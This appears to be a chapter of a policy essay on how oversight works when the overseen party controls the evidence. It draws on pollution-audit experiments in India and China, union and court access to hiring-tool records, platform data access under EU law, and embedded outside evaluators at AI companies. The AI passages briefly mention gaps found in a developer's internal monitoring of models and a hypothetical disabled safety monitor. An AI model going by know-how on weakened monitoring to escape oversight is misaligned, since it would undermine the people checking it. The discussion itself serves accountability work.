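Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this could happen. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for smoke particles, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and had placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

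Some of that gap could have been real, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, much as American cities had slightly cleaner air on monitored days. But a clean-up for the auditor's visit can't explain why the back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Invented figures could explain it, because an auditor making up a reading has no need to make it very low.

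### Honest reports and cleaner water

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The back-checks also allow the green-light test to be applied to the auditors' reports, if we assume that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. On that assumption, auditors in the old system passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit. A reading they passed had a 66% chance of being compliant, only slightly better than the 56% chance for any reading, audited or not. In the new system, auditors passed about 14% of the readings that were over the limit, and a pass was correct 92% of the time.

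Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo belongs to, reports this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference.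 Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, which is understandable because many plants were far above the limit. For one common measure of water pollution, plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, so a plant at that average could halve its pollution and still break the law.

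The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, and they were also the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits therefore deterred pollution because the regulator was willing to punish it. Publicity can't explain the result, because the auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, not to the public.

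The experiment tested the changes only as a package, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks could take higher pay without reporting more accurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some back-checks. Weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. The experiment did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else could have changed at the same time.

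### Whether the reform lasted

The leadership of Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but did not put it in place until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. Software now assigns auditors to plants across the state, so neither officials nor plants can choose the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price.

The statewide version may be weaker than the one in the experiment. *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, published by IGC, a research centre that also backed the work, lists random assignment, fixed fees and random checks, but no accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues had also warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. J-PAL's account, last updated in September 2022, describes the scheme as current policy but gives no later measurements of auditors' honesty or plants' pollution. The rules therefore lasted at least several years,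 but it is unclear whether auditors stayed honest.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, based on what they call strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. Even a quarter of those benefits would exceed the costs.

### Automatic air monitors in China

The economist Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) that Chinese local governments used to report their own progress towards the central government's air-pollution targets. The central government then automated the monitoring, starting on different days in different cities.

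*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared pollution readings just before and just after each city changed its monitoring equipment. Changing the equipment would not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump would suggest that the earlier figures had been too low. Reported levels of PM10, a common type of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33 of them.

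Under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. That pattern looks more like officials under pressure altering the figures than a technical difference that made the new equipment read higher. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch to the new equipment. It seems they had believed the old figures and protected themselves too little, so the false figures had probably harmed their health.

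### Live data that the regulator could not punish on

Surat's factories took part in a later experiment with automatic monitors in their chimneys. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) covers 373 plants, most of them assigned by lottery to groups that would install monitors at different times. The main comparison was between 141 plants in an early group and 139 in the last group. More than 70% of the plants surveyed at the start exceeded the particle limit. By mid-2019, 97% of the early plants with records were sending live data to the regulator, compared with none of the late ones.

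The researchers found no difference in emissions between the two groups.

One reason may be that the regulator could not punish a plant using the monitor's readings as evidence. Each week, the regulator sent a text message and an email to the five worst plants that were over the limit. A plant among the five worst for a second week got a letter, and after a third week it got a meeting. An inspector visited only after a fourth week in a row, and took a sample that could lead to legal action. A plant far over the limit but only the tenth worst in the group could expect no action. The inspections also began only in September 2018, a few months before the final survey.

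Greenstone, Pande and colleagues also point out that 40% of the late plants had installed monitors early, which might have changed their behaviour. Early installation seems less likely to explain the result, since few of those devices had been calibrated and none sent data to the regulator. The trial could also have missed a modest improvement, because the researchers had planned it to detect a fall of about 20%.

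The monitors had given inaccurate readings before that. To convert a monitor's signal into an amount of smoke, someone has to calibrate it against a manual sample. If a plant sets that conversion 40% too low, every later reading will be 40% too low, however often the monitor reports. In 2017 the regulator found that monitors calibrated by the plants themselves gave consistently lower figures than earlier inspections. Independent teams recalibrated the devices and found that true emissions were much higher.

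Surat then used such monitors in a market for particle emissions, which opened in 2019. Plants had to hold permits for the particles they emitted and could buy or sell them, and the regulator could penalise plants that exceeded their permits. Another lottery decided which plants joined first. J-PAL reports that those plants cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under the old rules. Both groups had monitors, so the monitors alone can't explain the difference. *Can pollution markets work?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that 99% of the plants in the market complied and that the cost of reducing pollution fell by more than 10%.

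### Stars on a public website

In June 2017, the regulator in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra began rating large plants from one to five stars, using its own samples from their chimneys, and posting the ratings on a website. According to EPIC-India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation*, just under 1,000 plants were eligible, and a randomly selected group entered the scheme first. This allowed EPIC-India, a research institute that helped design the ratings, to compare rated plants with similar unrated ones. IGC describes a further comparison, between plants whose ratings went on the website and plants that received theirs privately.

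The design avoids several faults of a compliance dashboard. The regulator takes the measurements, and every plant is rated on the same scale, which residents can understand at a glance. These are among the conditions Fung and colleagues set for disclosure to work.

Few results have been published. J-PAL says that a public rating made a plant more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator, but gives no result for emissions. The ratings were meant for residents and managers, yet the only recorded response came from the regulator, which had taken the samples itself. Perhaps officials found it harder to ignore a one-star plant once its rating was public.

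The scheme grew anyway. EPIC-India's *Star Rating* (2024) reports that it covers more than 400 plants, and the state of Odisha launched its own version in 2018, two years before the report on the Maharashtra pilot. Governments can favor such a scheme for reasons other than its effect on pollution.

### Complaints about figures that anyone could read

China publishes hourly emissions for 24,620 factories, which produce more than three-quarters of its industrial emissions. Contractors chosen by the environment ministry install the monitors, and cameras film the equipment. Local regulators can see every violation, but more than a third of these factories broke an emissions limit in 2019.

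In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when people complain about factories that break pollution limits. They randomly divided the factories into three groups, then checked the published data for violations every day for eight months in 2020. When a factory in the largest group broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately by contacting the local regulator or phoning the company. For the second group, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and tagged the regulator. Nobody in the experiment complained about the third group.

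| | Violations | Sulphur dioxide in smoke | Organic pollution in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private complaints | Down 24% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Public complaints | Down 62% | Down 12.2% | Down 3.7% |

The regulator already had all the facts in the complaints, so the volunteers can't have improved detection. Their complaints showed officials that somebody cared. Local officials had told the researchers that politicians wanted them to go easy on important employers, but that public unrest over pollution could end a career. Complaints that everybody can read increase the pressure from the public.

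To test this, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half the Weibo posts. The regulator became 40% more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65% more likely to show that it had inspected the factory. Such a large response to so few likes and shares suggests that officials were watching closely for early signs of protest. Threatening to tell higher officials or a newspaper made no measurable difference.

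Buntaine and colleagues checked whether factories had tampered with their monitors instead of cleaning up, and found no increase in data gaps or suspiciously low readings. They also checked whether inspectors had neglected other factories to deal with the complaints, by comparing cities where they had included 95% of factories with cities where they had included 70%. Factories that drew no complaints did not clearly get worse in the 95% cities. Sulphur dioxide in the open air, measured by monitors separate from those in the factories, was about 3.5% lower in those cities, although that result is only weakly significant.

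The volunteers spent less than five minutes on each complaint, but they had expert help from twelve graduate students in environmental science, who separated the real violations from the false ones. Only 5,366 of the 12,596 violations in the raw data were real. Most of the others came from faulty readings or from factories that had stopped production. A resident working alone from the same website would have made more false accusations than true ones.

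### Who measured, who saw and who could punish

| | Who measured | Who could see | Who could punish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old audits | An auditor the plant hired | The regulator | The regulator | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat, new audits | A randomly assigned auditor, with back-checks | The regulator | The regulator | False reports down about 80%, pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
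| Surat monitors | A machine the plant bought | The regulator | The regulator, but only after taking its own sample | No detectable change |
| Surat market | The same kind of machine | The regulator | The regulator, using the machine's data | Emissions down 20% to 30% |
| Maharashtra stars | The regulator | Everyone | The regulator | More legal notices, no emissions result |
| China, public complaints | A machine under central government rules | Everyone | The local regulator, after an inspection | Violations down 62% |

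The two Surat trials are the most useful comparison because the city, industry and type of monitor were much the same. Emissions fell when plants faced consequences for their readings. Trading also made it cheaper for plants to cut emissions, so the threat of a penalty may not explain the whole drop.

These results support the view that control of the evidence matters, but they also show that it isn't enough. The Surat regulator had live data from monitors that the plants could no longer calibrate themselves, yet there was no measurable change. Supporters of published monitoring can cite the Chinese trial, where complaints from about 15 volunteers a day made a difference across the country, but those volunteers used figures that the factories had little chance to alter. None of these trials shows that factories cut pollution just because they have to publish unchecked figures. The Maharashtra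 trial could show what publication adds when the figures are reliable, but its emissions results aren't available.

Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped run nearly all of this research, often in partnership with the regulators whose policies it tested, so independent teams should repeat it. It is reassuring that he and his colleagues also published the Surat trial that found no effect.

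### From chimneys to hiring tools

Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same answer, and the law already limits how much smoke is allowed. Parts of a hiring audit are similar. If an employer reported that 12 of the 60 women at site 2 had advanced when only six had, a second auditor with the records could count them and prove the report false. Random assignment, a central pool and surprise back-checks should all work for such counts.

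Fairness is harder to back-check. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women hold a forklift certificate. The tool selects half the certificate holders of each sex, so 20 men and 10 women advance. The impact ratio is 0.50, far below the customary threshold of 0.8, but women with the certificate advanced at the same rate as men with it. Two auditors could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the tool is discriminatory, because they disagree about whether the employer should require a certificate that new staff could earn in their first week.

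Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire when they are judging fairness. In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus if their readings matched a second measurement of the same smoke. If the bonus depended on matching a second auditor's opinion of fairness, auditors would do best to guess the conventional answer and leave out anything unusual they had noticed.

Hiring decisions are also harder to recheck later than factory pollution. A factory that was polluting last week is probably still polluting today, so a back-checker can take a fresh sample. A hiring decision happens once, and the employer keeps the record of it. Sending new test applications is only a partial substitute, because the company may recognise them.

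In Gujarat, invented pollution readings clustered just under the limit. Outsiders may be able to use the same clue to check published bias audits, where a large cluster of ratios between 0.80 and 0.82 would be suspicious. A shortage of ratios below 0.80 would be much weaker evidence of manipulation, because employers may not have published those audits.

Even honest audits might not change how employers use their tools. The plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were mostly those facing closure or loss of electricity. New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so employers with low ratios face no such pressure.

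## Access for overseers whose interests oppose the deployer's

Gujarat's reform made auditors neutral, whereas a union in a dispute with the employer at site 2 and a rejected applicant's lawyer both oppose the deployer, which here is the employer. They don't need a bonus to search hard, but the employer has more reason to keep them out than it would an auditor. The union may publish the worst number it finds in a leaflet, while an auditor who wants next year's contract is unlikely to embarrass her client.

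The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a case for partisan investigators in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose an official pays one investigator to look for evidence on both sides of a question, and can base the reward only on the decision that follows. If he finds strong evidence for each side, the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing. He therefore has a reason to stop early or hide the evidence for one side. Two investigators who are each rewarded when their own side wins don't have that problem, but each will hide whatever hurts their side. The arrangement works only if both can see the records and answer each other.

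In a dispute between an employer and a union, a compliance dashboard is the employer's evidence. The employer has the staff and the log to make its case, and the union has neither unless somebody gives it access. A hired auditor can usually count on some cooperation because her client wants the report finished. The union needs access terms that still work when the employer does only what the law requires, and the employer needs protection against leaks and unfair accusations.

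### Terms for a union at site 2

If the employer picks the question, it will probably ask whether the tool treats women fairly across the company, and the answer will be 0.89. The union should be able to ask about site 2, but it should write the question down before it sees any records. If the union named site 2 in advance, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one there less than 1% of the time. If it searched twenty fair sites for the worst one, it would find a gap that large about one time in eight.

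The union needs one row per application, with the site, date, sex, score and outcome but no names. It also needs a say in which applications count. Suppose the employer leaves out 36 of the 54 women who failed to advance at site 2 because it classes their applications as incomplete. Six of the remaining 24 women advanced, or 25%, so the impact ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.83. The employer may have an honest reason for leaving out incomplete applications, but the union can judge that only if it sees those rows too.

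The union should also choose the period the records cover. A manager who knows about a visit could lower the cut-off score the week before, so old records are safer than a fresh demonstration. The records also have to arrive before the grievance deadline. Timing matters with AI developers too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants access during development, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But a test of the final version can't show what earlier versions did inside the company.

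Both the union and the employer should interpret the results. The employer might answer that most jobs at site 2 required a forklift certificate, which the union would have an incentive to leave out. The employer should have time to reply, and the union should have to publish the reply, but the employer should not be able to edit the union's report.

A small union may be unable to afford an expert, but if the employer both chooses and pays the expert, the expert works for the employer. Instead, the employer can pay for an expert the union chooses, or the money can come from a central pool, as in Gujarat.

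The union most needs to publish how many men and women applied and advanced at each site. It has much less need to publish the vendor's code or anyone's score. If the employer had to approve the report, it would have an incentive to approve only good news. Giving the employer two weeks to point out errors before publication would protect it from most mistakes.

A right of access is worth little if the employer can refuse without consequences. A fine won't deter refusal if it costs less than the lawsuits that the log would bring. Secrecy can sometimes count against the organisation, though. In 2020 a court in Bologna heard a case that three Italian unions had brought against Deliveroo, the food-delivery company, over software that ranked riders for shifts. Deliveroo didn't show the court exactly how the software worked, but the judge still ruled that the ranking discriminated, because it penalised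 riders who missed a shift through illness or a strike in the same way as riders who simply hadn't turned up.

A teachers' union in Houston challenged the secret software that scored teachers' performance. In 2017, a federal judge let part of the case proceed because teachers had no way to check their scores. The school district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

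### What workers' representatives can demand

German law gives staff unusually strong rights over hiring. Employees elect a works council, which is legally separate from any union. An employer with more than 20 staff must inform the council before hiring anyone and show it the application papers, generally including those of rejected applicants. A works council at site 2 might therefore be able to count the women among the applicants itself.

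Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has also treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Before then, a council might have had to prove that it needed one. The employer pays, but the two sides must agree on who the expert is, what she will do and what she will charge. If they can't agree, a labour court decides, so an employer can still cause delay by arguing about the fee.

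Guidelines for selecting staff require the council's consent, even when AI helps to draw them up, and a conciliation board settles disagreements. A hiring tool's scoring rules may count as such guidelines. If they do, an employer that won't explain its tool risks being unable to use it.

In return, council members and their experts must keep any business secret that the employer has expressly marked as confidential. Revealing one is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The council must also cooperate with the employer in good faith and can't call a strike, which makes it a less adversarial overseer than a union.

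The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must tell workers' representatives what its automated systems monitor and decide, and which factors matter most. At least every two years, it must evaluate how those decisions affect workers, with the representatives taking part.

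The representatives may choose an expert to help them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. In a dispute, a court can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, with measures to protect it. As written, these terms meet most of the union's needs, but workers in a country that is late in passing its law may have to wait for them. It is also too early to know how well the terms work. They would not help at site 2, because the employer there is not a platform.

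American unions can demand information relevant to representing staff. Their right to information about outside applicants is weaker, because they represent existing employees. In the closest precedent, from the 1970s, the power company Detroit Edison rejected all the union members on its staff who had applied for a different job, because they had scored too low on aptitude tests. The union asked for the tests, the answer sheets and each person's score. The company offered to show the tests to a psychologist of the union's choice and to release the scores of anyone who consented.

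The National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to give everything to the union directly. In 1979 the Supreme Court disagreed, ruling five to four that the company could protect the questions from leaks and insist on consent before releasing a person's score. Neither concern applies much to a table of how many men and women advanced at each site, which contains no test questions or names.

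### Source code under court order

US courts in patent disputes routinely let one company's experts read a rival's source code. Federal judges in northern California publish a model order that keeps the code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet connection. Experts may not copy the code onto a device, but they can ask for paper copies of limited portions. The code's owner learns who the experts are beforehand and can object. Anyone who reads the code must stay out of related patent applications for two years.

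A similar order helped a criminal defendant in New York. The city's forensic laboratory had written software to estimate how likely a mixed sample was to contain a suspect's DNA. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to let the defence examine the code. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program left some data out of its calculations, possibly without its users' knowledge. The laboratory stood by the software.

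Adams couldn't discuss the code publicly until 2017, when Caproni lifted the order at the request of ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. In the meantime, other defendants had faced evidence from the same program. A secrecy order that protects a trade secret can therefore hide a possible fault from people outside the case.

The union's lawyer should ask for the settings, the record of changes to them and the log rather than the code, because the code would not show a cut-off score that the manager of site 2 had set. Access through a court also comes late, because somebody must first sue and persuade a judge that the claim deserves a hearing.

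### Researchers' rights to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms without having to sue. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

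If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create serious risks for security or for confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. A separate provision gives researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public. X's fine in 2025 was partly for obstructing that kind of research.

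*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compared the policies of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta up to December 2024 with eight of the article's provisions. None of the four complied fully. All got the top rating for providing a secure environment and the bottom rating for historical data. X and TikTok each got the bottom rating on four provisions. A broader survey of 19 services designated by the Commission also found none fully compliant. The eight social media platforms averaged 32%, and the two app stores 12%.

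These scores are rougher than they look. Reddit had not been designated, so the article did not apply to it. The route for approved researchers opened only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, so the platforms could hardly have complied with it in 2024. Some of the labels also don't match the Act. The paragraph labelled in the study as a requirement for historical data is about the alternatives a platform must propose. The scores also come from reading documents, not from applying for data, and a platform with missing documents got no credit.

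The study is more useful as an account of what data researchers could get at the time. X had ended free access in 2023 and charged up to $5,000 a month for a million posts. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow posts on its platforms. Commercial partners still had extensive access on all four platforms.

Burnat and Davidson describe an "accountability paradox" in which platforms restrict outside access as they rely more on AI. They list eight cases in which a platform introduced an AI feature and limited access within six months. This is weak evidence of a link, because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall close to one.

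Article 40 serves people with no stake in the result better than it serves the deployer's opponents. A union would find it awkward to use because its own researcher might struggle to show that she was independent, and a dispute at one workplace is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

No general law gives outsiders similar access to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, so the companies negotiate it themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish,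 because they feared for their trade secrets.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto their findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work on its premises: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two clearest sets of OpenAI terms. The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

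| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
| Company's control over reports | Can redact non-public information, but has no veto | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can ask for redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |
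| What the evaluator can reveal about its limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the programme's four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

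Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it (for example, that somebody switched off a safety monitor for a week) only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also gives the company some control over whether tips are published, and tips have exposed many frauds that auditors missed.

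These evaluators know far more than anyone looking at a trust page. Outside testers to whom OpenAI gave deep access earlier in 2026 found gaps in the company's internal monitoring. But the companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. An evaluator that wants to return next year has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a hired auditor. OpenAI says Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to oversight by a party with opposing interests.

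A company's redactions can remove much of the most useful evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

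A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but that he saw no reason to keep them from a committee that would treat them confidentially. He asked for the report by 11 December.

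METR published a conclusion that worries people, which is some evidence that its access is not theatre. Readers still have to take the reasoning largely on trust. METR has the right to say what is missing, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but a rival expert can't find a mistake in evidence she can't see. Byrne's committee is closer to an overseer with opposing interests, because Anthropic did not choose it. Committees of the House can formally demand papers, though they rarely force anyone to comply.

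Anthropic had also declined that September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. That testing was voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The value of these audits will still depend on who selects the auditors, what they can see and how much of their reports the public can read.

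### Protecting secrets and personal data

AI companies have a real problem protecting secrets, because the information they most want to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. One person told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The measures under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators at work, which could discourage employees from speaking openly. Another measure would bar evaluators from working inside two rival companies at the same time, which is close to the two-year ban in the patent orders and does little harm.

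Who settles a dispute over a redaction matters more. A judge decides in a lawsuit, and a regulator decides under Article 40. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This is better than letting the managers whose work Transluce is examining decide, but the committee is still part of the organisation.

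Platforms often cite privacy when they refuse to give researchers data. Burnat and Davidson doubt that this is the main reason, since the same platforms give commercial partners more data than researchers get. They accept that the privacy risk is real. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app that a university researcher had built.

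One proposal is to let researchers analyse data inside a secure system that releases only results. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers so that it is hard to tell whether any one person is in the data. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the protection, and lower values mean more noise. At an epsilon of 1, the strictest value that Burnat and Davidson propose, a simple count is usually off by no more than three.

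The union could accept that much noise at site 2. Even if it raised the reported number of successful women from 6 to 9 and cut the number of successful men from 18 to 15, the impact ratio would be only 0.60. But each further question about the same people uses up some of their privacy protection. If the union had to divide its allowance among ten questions, each count could easily be off by 20 or 30, and a count of six would be useless. It would be simpler to remove the names and show the table to an expert who has promised confidentiality.

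Cost is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. Burnat and Davidson guess that a secure research system would cost a large platform $2 million to $5 million to set up, whereas handing over the site 2 log would cost almost nothing. To address the cost of experts, the EU's directive exempts smaller platforms from paying and requires the expense to be proportionate.

### Capture and bad-faith accusations

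An evaluator may grow too close to the company it examines. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but the prospect of such a purchase could influence an evaluator far more than a fee.

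An overseer whose interests oppose the deployer's is harder to win over, but the two can still make a deal. For example, a union might learn that one of an employer's sites rejects nine in ten women who apply, then agree to keep quiet in exchange for a pay rise. Its members would benefit, while the rejected applicants, who are not members, would never find out. A regulator or an applicant's lawyer should therefore be able to get the same records, and the union should not be able to sign away the right to publish the rejection counts.

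Employers worry more about opponents who search for anything that could hurt them. In Amsterdam, for example, Uber argued that drivers who had requested their records under data-protection law, with a union's support, were abusing that law because they wanted the data for other purposes, including their dispute with the company. A court rejected that argument in 2021 because having a further use for the data did not make the request abusive. In 2023 an appeal court ordered Uber to explain some automated decisions to drivers, and later that year another court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

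Honest opponents also make false accusations, as the volunteers in the Chinese pollution trial would have done if trained students hadn't checked the data. A union that publishes "women a third as likely to advance" should have to include the underlying numbers (6 of 60 and 18 of 60), the question it wrote down beforehand, and the employer's answer. An employer that still believes the union lied can sue. Neither measure prevents an unfair leaflet, but the published details give a journalist enough information to recognize one.

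### Whether an expert or an AI tool makes up for lack of expertise

A union official who hires an expert still has to decide whether to believe the expert, but can at least choose someone who shares the union's interest in finding the fault. That choice isn't available when the employer orders the audit. The New York defence lawyers could not have found the missing data in the DNA software themselves, but their expert did. An expert who wants more work from unions may see discrimination where there is none, and the main protection against that is the employer's reply.

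An AI tool costs much less than an expert. Current models can easily calculate selection rates for each site from a log, test whether a gap is likely to be due to chance, and explain the result in plain language. They can also suggest questions an official would not have thought of, such as whether the gap began when the manager changed a setting. This could help officials notice omissions, which participants in earlier experiments were especially bad at spotting.

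There is little direct evidence on whether an assistant's help makes lay overseers more accurate. An official who can't check the arithmetic may accept a confidently stated mistake, and an assistant asked to find discrimination may report some that isn't there. She can first test it on invented logs for which she knows the answer, including one where nothing is wrong. She should also avoid uploading applicants' records to a service that may keep them, or using a tool from the vendor that sold the employer its hiring software.

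Neither an expert nor an AI model can analyse rows that the employer deleted before it handed over the log. The union could catch some deletions by asking members who applied for promotion at site 2 to check whether their applications are in the log. It has no list of outside applicants, so it can't check for their applications in the same way.

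## Records that an opponent can check

The union at site 2 can't see rows that the employer has deleted, but it can test the remaining rows by picking some at random and comparing each with a record the employer doesn't control, such as the applicant's copy of her rejection email. Election officials and browser makers have built much larger systems on the same idea, for people who don't trust whoever keeps the record.

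### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and an overseer checks n of them at random, the chance that she catches at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fraction p of the records in a log are false, an opponent who checks n records at random will miss every false one with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she needs to check 299 records if 1% are false and 59 if 5% are. The size of the log hardly matters, so a sample of 299 works about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand.

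An opponent who samples 299 rows and finds nothing wrong has good evidence that fewer than 1% of the log's rows are false, but a log of 100,000 rows could still contain hundreds of false ones.

In a small log, the union can check fewer rows if it considers which way the employer would lie. Suppose the employer records that 12 of the 60 women at site 2 advanced when only six did. Six of the site's 120 rows are then false, and the union would have to check 47 random rows for a 95% chance of finding one. But all six are among the 12 rows for women recorded as advancing, so checking four of those at random gives a 97% chance.

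The formula assumes that the overseer has the right to draw the sample herself, that she draws it after the employer can no longer change the log (audit dates should be secret for the same reason), and that each check reveals the truth. But if the union says that it picked four rows at random and all four were false, the employer might reply that the union picked the worst ones.

### Convincing the loser of an election

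Election officials face the same problem, because the losing side has reason to doubt both the count and the people who check it. In a risk-limiting audit, auditors compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Seven US states required such audits as of August 2026, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

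The audit needs paper records that the voter could read, because checking a machine's totals against the same machine's files could repeat its mistakes. Officials also list where every ballot is. In the most efficient kind of audit, they make a final record of how the machine read each ballot before anyone knows which ballots the audit will examine.

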